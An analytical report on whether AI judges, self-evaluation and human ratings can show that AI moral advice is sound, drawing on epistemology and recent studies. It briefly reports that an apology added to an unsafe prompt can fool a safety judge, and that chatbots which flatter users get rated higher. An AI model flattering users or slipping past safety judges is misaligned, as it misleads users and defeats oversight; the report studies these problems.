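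The two studies are compatible because a model can list the same considerations both times and still weigh them differently in its verdict. Kilov and colleagues did not measure that weighing. The distractions also often changed how many features the models listed. The researchers think the models were only dividing the same content more or less finely, but they can't rule out that their similarity measure missed real moral differences.

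This was a test of invariance on moral text, and Kilov and colleagues point out that invariance is necessary but not sufficient. A model that gave the same generic list for every version of a case would pass. The researchers avoided using an AI judge because they would first have had to know that it could recognise what matters morally, which was the ability they were testing. They therefore did not test whether a judge lowers its score when advice gets worse.

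Changing a moral verdict in response to context isn't always a mistake. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding context about consequences, emotions or relationships made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break a moral rule. Consequences had the largest effect on average. A utilitarian would expect a verdict to change when the consequences do, while a strict Kantian might say the rule still holds. The same change could therefore count as sensitivity under one theory and as a failure of invariance under the other. A developer has to decide which edits should change the verdict before calculating *S* and *R* for moral advice.

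### The case against AI judges, and the case for rubrics

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted AI judges before properly testing them. It disputes four common assumptions: that the judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can safely be used at larger scale, and are cheap.

Against the first assumption, they argue that the human ratings used to validate judges are often poor. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, human raters were told to assess fluency by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Later studies used these ratings to test AI judges but gave the judges different definitions of fluency, or none, and different scales. A high correlation between the human and AI scores therefore doesn't show that both were rating the same quality.

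The objection to judges' capability bears most directly on moral advice. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which models applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confused separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. They also cite work in which adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could make a safety judge classify it as harmless. A judge of moral advice with the same weakness might accept "Tell the manager before you ask her" if the adviser apologized for suggesting something so difficult.

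Chehbouni and colleagues warn that developers use related models to write training data, train new models and test them, so errors and favouritism can pass from one stage to the next. They accept that AI judges usually cost less than people, but say this comparison leaves out the energy the models use and the income human raters lose. Both matter, though they have little to do with whether a particular score is right. Chehbouni and colleagues want researchers to test a judge for each task and purpose, not to abandon AI judges.

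Better instructions might fix much of this. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 25% of pairs when the answers were similar in quality. The researchers suspected that the judges were changing their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, this inconsistency fell by 16.1%. Contradictory rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell by 11.0%.

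People were inconsistent too. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 of the questions. Their verdicts conflicted on 33% of the pairs with similar answers, compared with 25% for Gemini. But the students' figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people, because different students saw the two orders.

These improvements are in consistency, and a judge that called every pair a tie would get the best possible score on both measures. Still, consistency seems to be a useful sign of accuracy in practice. Feng and colleagues found that, across 13 models, less consistent judges made more errors on two human-labelled datasets, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. None of this measures whether a judge notices that moral advice has got worse, and a judge whose own rubric leaves out confidentiality will consistently overlook it.

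Requiring evidence is another way to improve a judge. The judge that Iranmanesh and colleagues used had to quote the user's words before scoring, and it agreed closely with local annotators. That agreement reflects the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the quoting contributed. Requiring a judge to explain its score doesn't necessarily provide evidence of how it reached that score. Chehbouni and colleagues note that studies of judges' explanations had checked whether they were coherent or consistent, but not whether they gave the real basis for the score.

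A specific rubric that also requires a quotation should still help judges catch the order edit. The judge could be required to check whether the answer tells the colleague to get the woman's agreement before speaking to the manager, and to quote the sentence that does so. "Tell the manager before you ask her" would fail. But whoever wrote that criterion has already decided that her agreement must come first, and a judge that applied it to the school bus driver case would mark down advice that may well be right.

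## Is checking yourself always circular?

Even if an AI judge caught every bad edit, it would be applying some moral standard, and we could still ask whether that standard is right. When the same model is both adviser and judge, it checks its advice against the standard in question. Most philosophers think something is wrong with relying on a source of beliefs to show that the source itself is reliable, but they disagree about what is wrong, and some doubt that anyone can avoid doing this altogether.

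### Track records without an outside check

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect a track record. For example, somebody looks out of the window, believes there is a goldfinch outside, and is right. If 97% of a large sample of such beliefs are true, perception seems reliable. But checking whether there was a goldfinch also means looking. Asking a second person to look "hardly changes the logic of the situation", and a camera only delays the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

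In the crudest kind of circular argument, the conclusion is also one of the premises. Here the premises are about goldfinches, not reliability, but anyone who accepts them is already trusting perception in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

The hypothetical developer's argument has the same form. In the first dilemma, the adviser recommended a private conversation, and that was sound. The argument repeats this step for each of the 200 dilemmas, with whatever the adviser recommended. Anyone can confirm what the adviser recommended, but the only evidence that its advice was sound comes from the judge, which is the same model.

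Jonathan Vogel gave a well-known example of such reasoning in 2000, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells it. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's gas gauge is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many readings, the gauge has a perfect record, and she infers that it is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge happens to work, so each of her steps seems justified under reliabilism, but she has plainly not tested the gauge.

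Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing his own colour vision in the same way. Someone across the room holds up a card. It looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his eyes worked. Cohen points out that he could have predicted that verdict before seeing any cards.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls this sort of test a "no-lose investigation" and illustrates it with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. Afterward the king knows no more than before, even if every story was true. Titelbaum appeals to an old principle: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either."

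The invented developer is slightly better off than the king, because the judge gave ten answers a three. Whether that helps depends on why the judge scored them low. If the reason was muddled paragraphs, the scores are no better evidence about moral soundness than the jester's stories were about his love life.

### More copies of the same newspaper

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who tries to check his memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable. If he has no way to test the picture, Wittgenstein argues, it can't confirm the time. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

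Running the same judge ten times on the same answer can show that a score was a fluke, but it can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time. Judges from other companies are a weaker check than fully independent judges would be, because their errors are correlated with the first judge's.

If the developer believes the judge's verdicts only because of trust in the model, scoring 200 different dilemmas gives no more reason to trust it than scoring one dilemma repeatedly. Cohen discusses a parallel case from Jonathan Weisberg. Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's paper, concludes that it is true, and becomes very slightly more confident in the next sentence. Cohen and Weisberg agree that she isn't entitled to even this small increase. She believed the first sentence only because she already trusted the paper, so it can't give her a further reason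 to trust it.

### How much a high score should change your mind

Probability theory makes the problem more precise. Let someone think it 50% likely that a piece of advice is sound, so that the odds are even. Bayes' theorem gives the odds after a high score:

odds after = odds before × P(high score | sound) / P(high score | unsound)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The next table compares two invented judges, one easily swayed by fluent writing and one that responds much more to whether the advice is sound.

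| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high score if the advice is sound | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a high score if it is unsound but fluent | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Belief that it is sound after a high score | 51% | 82% |
| Belief that it is sound after a low score | 33% | 11% |

For the first judge, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a high score raises the belief that the advice is sound from 50% to 51%. For the second judge, the ratio is 4.5. The first judge gives sound advice a high score slightly more often than the second does, but its high scores are weaker evidence because it gives them to unsound advice almost as often.

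A developer might reply, correctly, that small amounts of evidence can add up. Suppose the question is now whether the adviser is sound in general, and each score is independent evidence about that, with the same two probabilities. Then 200 high scores in a row from the first judge would multiply the odds by 1.056^200, or about 50,000. This is the best case for large-scale self-evaluation, and it depends entirely on the scores being independent and the ratio being above 1.

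The ratio is exactly 1 when the adviser and the judge share a moral error. For example, the judge will find nothing missing from the model's advice whether or not the model neglects people outside the conversation, the fault described earlier. If the chance of a high score is *p* in both cases, the likelihood ratio is *p*/*p* = 1, and 1 to the power of 200 is still 1. Someone who began 50% confident that the model lacks this fault should still be 50% confident after 200 high scores. Low scores don't help either, because they are equally likely in both cases.

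In practice a developer won't know whether the judge shares the adviser's error. Let *s* be the probability that it does, if the adviser has one. A judge that shares the error gives high scores with probability 0.95, as it would to sound advice, and a judge that doesn't share it gives them with probability 0.20. After *n* high scores in a row, the odds have grown by a factor of

0.95ⁿ / (*s* × 0.95ⁿ + (1 − *s*) × 0.20ⁿ)

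As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*s* and never passes it.

| Chance that the judge shares the error | Belief after 1 high score | Belief after 200 high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 91% |
| 50% | 62% | 67% |
| 90% | 52% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The first few high scores produce nearly all of the rise in belief, because they make it unlikely that the adviser has an error the judge would have noticed. They don't make an error the judge shares any less likely. With *s* at 50%, the third high score brings the belief to about 66.5%, and the other 197 add almost nothing. To go above the limit, the developer needs a reason other than more scores to think *s* is lower.

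### Do people have the same problem?

If self-checking is always worthless, people can't show that their own perception is reliable either, because nobody can test perception without using it. Alston thinks that memory, introspection and reasoning are probably in the same position. He calls these sources of belief basic because any otherwise good argument for their reliability has to use them.

Alston concludes that a track-record argument can justify its conclusion even though it is circular. On many accounts, a person who sees a tree is justified in believing that there is a tree, without first having to prove that eyesight is reliable. The argument's premises can be justified in the same way, and they can then justify the conclusion. The circularity does make the argument useless for convincing someone who doubts perception, since that person won't accept the premises. It also means that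 nobody can justify all their beliefs at once. Alston doesn't think either limit prevents people from having justified beliefs.

Forbidding circularity altogether looks worse than allowing some. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a source had to be proved reliable before anyone could learn from it, the proof would need a second source, which would need a third, and so on until the argument came back to one it had already used. This is the ancient problem of the criterion. It leads to radical scepticism, and most philosophers would rather accept some circularity.

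This defence helps an AI adviser only a little. If a model's moral judgement is good, someone who relies on it might be justified in doing so, and perhaps even in trusting its opinion of its own advice. But Alston himself later pointed out that the same conditional applies to crystal balls, since if they are reliable, a crystal ball can be used to show it. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell good sources from bad ones, and so does someone choosing between two AI advisers.

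Perception also has advantages that the adviser lacks. People have no choice about using their senses, but Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank, and the developer could check the adviser by asking a caseworker or finding out what happened to people who followed its advice. A circular argument also can't remove a doubt that has specific grounds, such as the self-preference that researchers have measured in AI judges, because the doubt applies equally to the argument's premises.

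### Is it easier to spot a mistake than to avoid one?

Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, even if solving it took an hour. Writers find typos in their own drafts the next morning. Similarly, a model might leave out the mother when answering the sister's question, but catch the omission when asked to list everyone the advice affects.

This is a good reply to the equal-likelihood argument where it applies. If the model can recognise the flaw, a flawed answer is less likely than a sound one to get a high score, so the score carries information. The judge can be useful without being a better moral thinker than the adviser, as long as its task is easier or it pays attention to something different.

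The reply covers cases where a model fails to apply a standard it has, but not cases where the standard itself is mistaken. People who solve and check a sudoku agree on the rules, whereas the rules are part of what is in dispute when a model judges moral advice. If the model treats a carer's need for money as an excuse for taking it without permission, it will probably judge the brother's case the same way on a second look.

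Even for lapses, a developer has to show that the judge notices them, because judges missed about two in three overstated scientific claims in the test described in the previous section. The judge may also do better if it has information that the adviser lacked. The judge in HearsayBench had such information, but people supplied it, so to that extent the evaluation was no longer a self-evaluation.

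### Why criticism can count for more than praise

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he would say yes either way. But if the man replied, "No, I lied to you on Tuesday," his answer would be worth following up, because few people would say that if they had told the truth.

The first of the two invented judges shows the same asymmetry. Its high score raised a 50% belief that an answer was sound by only about one point, but its low score cut that belief by 17 points, to 33%. The judge gives low scores to 5% of sound answers and 10% of unsound ones, so an unsound answer is twice as likely to get one. Because low scores are rare, this small difference in frequency has a large effect on the belief. A judge that usually rates its own model too highly can therefore still provide useful evidence when it gives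 a low score.

This depends on the judge not criticizing answers too readily. Models usually follow instructions, so one told to find a weakness will probably find one. If it found a "serious flaw" in 95% of unsound answers and 90% of sound ones, its criticism would be worth as little as the first judge's praise. A developer can estimate how often the judge finds serious flaws in sound answers by including some that careful readers consider good.

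A specific criticism is also useful because somebody can check it. If the judge writes that the advice never mentions who would care for the mother, the developer can read the advice and see whether that is true. The judge's reliability then doesn't matter, because the evidence is in the advice. A judge's comments may therefore be worth reading even when its scores are useless, as with GPT-5.5 in the counselling study.

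Contradictions are even stronger evidence. If the adviser says the sister must not report her brother, but that a brother in the same situation must report his sister, at least one answer is wrong unless the siblings' sex matters morally. We can tell this without knowing which answer is wrong. But if talking to the brother and calling a social worker are both acceptable, the adviser can recommend one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without contradicting itself.

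Passing such a test is some evidence in the adviser's favour, but only against random errors. The philosopher Alvin Goldman noted that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. Cohen accepts that a colour test with no such inconsistencies gives some support to the view that his eyes work, but adds that he would pass just as easily if red things always looked green to him. Similarly, an adviser that always undervalued the mother's interests would be consistent enough to pass.

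### Reflective equilibrium

People also seem to use their own moral reasoning to check that reasoning. John Rawls described this process as a search for reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgements, meaning moral judgements made calmly and without a personal stake in the answer, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one or the other, and continues until the principles and judgements fit together.

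For example, somebody might believe that people should never pass on what they learn in confidence. Then they consider the school bus driver who has blackouts, and they are sure that the manager needs to know. They could keep the principle and give up the judgement about the driver. More likely, they will change the principle to allow disclosure when others are in serious danger, and then test the new version on the colleague whose illness endangers nobody. They compare their moral views only with other moral views throughout this process.

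If this is a respectable way for people to reason about morality, there is no obvious reason a model couldn't do something similar. A model can compare an answer with its answers to hundreds of related cases, which few people have the patience to do. Some of its starting judgements probably also deserve some trust, since it learned them from a great deal of human moral thought.

But a judge that gives an answer a five for "moral soundness" may not have compared it with any principle or other case, and the score doesn't have to lead to any change. The comparison with Rawls supports self-evaluation only if the model tests its judgements against cases and principles that might conflict with them, and revises its advice when they do. Having copies of a model discuss a case doesn't guarantee this, as the groups that discussed Reddit dilemmas showed.

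The philosopher Richard Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium on the grounds that making a set of beliefs coherent doesn't make them more likely to be true if there was no reason to believe them in the first place. A slave owner could have brought his principles and his judgements into perfect agreement. Rawls later answered that people should also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them. In ordinary life, people also meet others who disagree with them and whom their principles may harm. This corrects them only sometimes, as the history of slavery shows, but it exposes them to objections they didn't come up with themselves, whereas a model that produces both the advice and the objections has to imagine the mother's complaint before it can answer it.

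### Letting AI suggest and people decide

One way to avoid the circularity is to use the model only for work that doesn't require showing that its judgment is sound. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, borrows the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they give grounds for accepting them. Rivelli would allow AI in the first but not in the second.

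The proposed method is for institutions that make policy. Software first maps the literature on a problem. A few human experts then choose a guiding moral principle, such as precaution, and work with a language model to turn it into several competing proposals, each written as a step-by-step procedure. A committee of other people debates the proposals without AI. It can amend them or reject them all, and must record its reasons and any dissent. After adopting a proposal, the institution monitors the results and revises the procedure if they are not what it expected.

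A committee would be too much for one family's argument about rent, but the same division of labour could still work. The adviser could raise the possibility that the sister's brother might stop providing care, or that their mother might have agreed to the payments before she became ill. The sister can look into both, and they are useful to her without a score for moral soundness.

Rivelli expects the objection that the committee will simply approve what the AI produced, which would pass off a machine's judgement as a human one. He replies that several competing options force people to compare, that errors are easier to find in a step-by-step procedure than in persuasive prose, and that committee members have to write down their own reasons. These precautions are sensible, but Rivelli doesn't test whether they work. Options from one model could also all leave out the same thing. A committee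 choosing between three plans for protecting elderly people's savings might not notice that none of them mentions who provides the care.

Rivelli claims that AI output carries no independent justificatory weight, because data can't determine which moral framework a machine should adopt, people must choose the biases built into every learning system, and applying a norm to a real situation takes human judgement. At most, these reasons show that a model's values come from people. The scale on a thermometer also comes from people, and its readings are still evidence. If independent checks showed that a model's moral warnings were usually right, it would be odd to ignore a new warning because it came from a model.

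Rivelli would answer that only a person can endorse a reason and take responsibility for it, which he presents as the one thing his theory requires readers to accept. This is plausible as a claim about accountability, but it doesn't follow that advice is sound when a person endorses it, or that an argument is bad when nobody has. If a committee took full responsibility for a terrible decision, people would know whom to blame under Rivelli's method, which matters a great deal in government, but someone would still need to check the committee's moral judgement. Including citizens on the committee, as he suggests in reply to the charge of elitism, would add points of view without removing that need.

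### What a self-check is good for

Self-evaluation is still useful for tasks that don't require trusting the model's judgment of its own soundness. The first is finding errors. The invented developer could ask the judge to name one specific fault in each of the 200 answers, or to report that it found none, and then have people check the faults. If the judge named faults in 60 answers and readers confirmed 35 of them, the developer would have 35 answers to fix and a fair idea of how often the judge raises false alarms. This would not show that the other 140 answers were sound, since the judge may have missed faults in those too.

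Testing consistency needs even less trust, because it doesn't use the judge's opinion of its own consistency. The developer can write pairs of dilemmas that differ only in details that shouldn't matter, such as names, and have a program flag the pairs that get different recommendations. People have to decide which details shouldn't matter and whether the flagged answers really conflict.

A judge can also help to choose between drafts, even if it is too unreliable to certify advice. If it picks the better of two drafts 60% of the time, it will choose correctly in about 120 of 200 dilemmas, compared with about 100 for a coin flip. The developer needs outside evidence for the 60% figure, and should check it again after many rounds of selection because of the feedback loop described earlier. Selection also can't add anything that both drafts lack. If both advise the sister to confront her brother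 without addressing who will look after their mother, the chosen draft won't address it either.

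## Can agreement with people supply the missing standard?

When a model's self-score can't show that its moral advice is sound, developers usually turn to people. They can ask the public to rate the advice, compare the adviser's verdicts with people's verdicts, or have experts write the standard. This evidence is better than a self-score because it comes from outside the adviser. But people can also be wrong about morality, and when they rate advice, they often judge something other than whether it is right.

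### AI against "The Ethicist"

The best-known comparisons use "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. In a 2025 journal article, Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The advantage was slight, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that there was no significant difference in how nuanced the advice seemed.

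The 59.6% preference for ChatGPT mentioned at the start of this report comes from a separate study at the Wharton School. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) gives the fullest account. The researchers used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have seen Appiah's answers. They also gave GPT-4 one of his other replies to imitate, so that raters would compare the advice and not the prose style. Without knowing who had written the answers, some raters scored single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers and chose the more useful one.

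An earlier working paper on the same data, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), gives the average scores for each group.

| Raters | Appiah's average | GPT-4's average | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55.5% |

Meincke and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 scored 0.11 points (0.08 standard deviations) higher than Appiah, after allowing for differences between raters and dilemmas. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's, so a large advantage for Appiah is unlikely, at least in these raters' judgment. The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because only six of the academics and clergy gave scores and only 11 made choices.

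The raters imagined the dilemma was their own and said how useful the advice would be. Terwiesch and Meincke chose this question because they think most dilemmas have no single best answer. They accept that "useful" is vague, and that one rater may have had practical advice in mind and another compassion. Advice can be practical or compassionate without being right. The sister might find a script for confronting her brother very useful, even if she ought not to confront him.

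A second experiment, with 642 people, shows how much ratings can depend on things outside the advice. When participants didn't know who had written the answers, they scored Appiah's 0.11 points below GPT-4's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the answers were labeled, they scored Appiah's 0.28 points above GPT-4's. The words were the same in both cases, so the labels alone moved the gap by about 0.4 points, several times the difference the first experiment found between the two advisers.

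Researchers can hide the source of moral advice from raters more easily than they can remove its style. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 US adults rate moral explanations by GPT-4 and by people, again without knowing the source. The raters scored GPT-4's explanations higher, but the human explanations came from undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the model's writing style. Meincke and colleagues also say their raters judged substance and delivery together.

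Still, raters were responding to more than smooth prose. On four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice were less inclined to choose the AI than people who had read no advice. Most of these were low-drama questions, such as whether beachgoers may move gear left to reserve a spot. Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

In Scientific American's article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a broader objection. If Appiah reaches an answer after long thought and a casual reader finds it hard to accept, Marcus sees no reason to trust the reader more. Averaging adds to this problem because, as Terwiesch and Meincke point out, it penalises controversial advice. They suggest that a person might be better off with two answers scoring 1 and 7 than with one scoring 5, since the person can ignore the bad one. This is a good argument against ranking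 advisers by average rating, though somebody who can't tell which answer is bad may prefer the 5.

### Advice that people like too much

The raters in these studies were reading about other people's problems. People who ask about their own problems want to have been in the right, which gives them a further reason to misjudge the answer.

In one of the experiments Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

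This is worse than noise in the ratings, because higher ratings go with worse effects. Suppose one adviser tells the sister that her brother has betrayed the family and nobody could blame her for reporting him. Another asks whether she has offered to share the work of looking after their mother. The sister may well give the first adviser a five and the second a three. A developer who trained an adviser on such ratings would teach it to flatter.

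Being less willing to repair a conflict isn't always bad. Someone whose partner hits them may be better off not reconciling. But a flattering adviser takes the user's side both in such cases and in ordinary quarrels, so the user's approval can't be used to tell them apart.

Terwiesch and Meincke suspected that GPT-4's good ratings in their study partly reflected training to be agreeable. Developers train models partly on human feedback, which probably discourages controversial statements. Other research has found faults behind popular answers. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that were even more biased toward inaction in moral dilemmas than people are and, unlike people, were also biased in how they answered yes-or-no questions. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that high ratings for AI advice don't mean the advice is more sound.

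### The same verdict for different reasons

Comparing verdicts avoids some of these problems. People first say what they think is right without seeing any advice, so the adviser's charm can't influence their answers. The developer then checks whether the adviser's verdicts match theirs.

How closely a model appears to agree with people depends on the statistic used. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of ChatGPT's ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly on 52 of the situations. ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower. Correlation can miss these differences completely because it measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a model doubled every human rating's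 distance from the middle of the scale, its ratings would be exaggerated but still correlate perfectly with the human ones.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked at the reasons behind matching verdicts. They chose 500 short cases from an existing collection, covering five kinds of moral question. Three people and seven models judged each case. For three of the five kinds, the people and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list, which included harm, honesty and keeping promises.

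The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. That is about as often as the people agreed with one another. To compare reasons where annotators could pick several, the researchers used Jaccard overlap:

overlap = (number of reasons both chose) / (number of reasons either chose)

If a person picks harm and honesty, and a model picks harm and respect, they share one of the three reasons, so the overlap is 0.33.

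| Moral principles chosen for | Between people | Between people and models | Between leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

The low overlap between people and models in the middle column is only slightly below the overlap among people in the first, so most of the disagreement about reasons isn't peculiar to AI. The leading models, however, are strikingly alike. If they all cite the same reasons, a panel of AI judges could easily mistake their shared view for the only reasonable one.

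People and models differed more clearly in the reasons they favoured. In one set of cases, they judged whether an excuse releases somebody from a duty. For example, a driver who should pay cash at a toll booth refuses "because I stole this car". All three people and every model rejected this excuse, but two of the people said it was irrelevant to the duty, whereas every model said it was morally wrong. Across all such cases, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

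Both reasons give the right verdict on the stolen car, but they could give different verdicts in other cases. If the driver says "because I borrowed this car", the excuse is just as irrelevant, but nothing is wrong with how he got the car. A model that rejected the first excuse only because stealing is wrong might accept the second.

In the excuse cases, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, at 26.9%, while the models cited it much less and preferred harm, respect and justice. This difference could affect advice about the woman who told a colleague in confidence that she was ill. An adviser that treats disclosing her illness as slightly disrespectful might think a tactful explanation to her afterwards is enough, but one that treats it as a broken promise is less likely to think so.

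These results rest on only five judges, all from a broadly Central European background, and on cases the researchers picked by hand. Machidon and colleagues also stress that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict, which is true of people too. But an adviser's reasons matter even if they had no part in producing the advice, because the user may apply them to the next decision.

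### Opinions that change when you ask again

Agreement also requires a settled opinion to agree with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often don't have one. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no view on, or made up a view on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

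Some people gave inconsistent scores in two datasets of human ratings that researchers use to train and study AI models. One person rated the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When one person rated two requests with equivalent meanings, the scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases and within 15 points in 70.8%, so most of these ratings were fairly stable.

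Such mistakes weren't random in the harm ratings, so averaging many people's ratings can't be relied on to remove them. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. An unchanged model could therefore go from agreeing perfectly with the majority on those requests to disagreeing with it because the developer changed which raters to include.

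The consistent raters aren't necessarily right either. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so a ceiling effect may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

These datasets concern harmful requests and chatbot replies, not moral advice, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that all ratings are like this. But questions about advice have the features that they think make answers unstable. Such questions are unfamiliar and involve values, and words like "helpful" mean different things to different people. A stranger who reads about the brother and the rent for 40 seconds may have no opinion yet on what the sister should do. If the stranger clicks "confront him" and the adviser says the same, the adviser may have matched an answer with no opinion behind it. Matching what the stranger thought after a week, or after hearing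 from the brother, would mean more.

### What philosophers wrote, and what an AI judge did with it

Experts should have more settled views. MoReBench, the checklist benchmark introduced earlier, relies on them more heavily than any other large test of AI moral reasoning. Professional philosophers wrote rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each rubric in the public half has 10 to 30 criteria, with weights from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. An AI judge reads the model's answer and says yes or no to each criterion. The score for a case is then

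score = (total weight of the criteria that earn credit) / (total weight of all the criteria)

with minus signs ignored. A positive criterion earns credit if the answer meets it, and a negative one if the answer avoids it. Suppose the sister's rubric gives 3 for asking who would care for her mother, 2 for asking whether the mother agreed to the payments, and −3 for recommending threats. An answer that covers the care, forgets the payments and threatens nobody scores 6/8, or 75%.

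Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%, and many readers took this as a sign that the models reason poorly about morality. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, June 2026) argues that the benchmark underrates them.

Zhu and Lazar's first argument is that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models wrote an answer, and a good answer leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and had the benchmark's judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, check how much of the human rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

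| Model | Score of its ordinary answer | Share of human rubric its own rubric captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Frontier models can evidently identify most of what the philosophers thought important. The general point about the two tasks also seems right, since nobody would want the sister to get a list of 25 considerations.

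But the small models in the bottom half of the table did almost as well at writing rubrics. Mistral 7B, which is years old, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge, but the test may instead be too easy. The instructions asked for at least 20 criteria, and a long list of general ones, such as "considers everyone affected", could seem to cover almost anything a philosopher wrote. The scoring also favours a lenient judge more than the original benchmark does. When the judge marks an answer, a yes to a negative criterion lowers the model's score, but in the rubric test every yes raises it. A judge that always said yes would give every model 100%. Zhu and Lazar don't report a control such as scoring each rubric against a *different* dilemma's human rubric, which would show how much of the 80-odd per cent comes from generic criteria.

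Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they also counted 5,748 considerations that only the models raised and 2,542 that only the philosophers raised. In one dilemma, a music journalist was deciding whether to write about a favourite band after allegations against its singer. GPT-5.4 noted that being a fan might bias the journalist, and that he could consult an editor. The philosopher noted that the other members of the band might be blameless. Each list contains relevant considerations that the other lacks, which is a good reason to use them together. The counts are less informative, because the models wrote longer rubrics. Many of the models' extra points were also about how to present an answer, such as giving practical steps, and the two sides raised similar numbers of points about consequences.

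### Were the philosophers' rubrics too narrow?

The philosophers who wrote MoReBench's rubrics were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, not criteria tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to check all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and propose new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the changes. The process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

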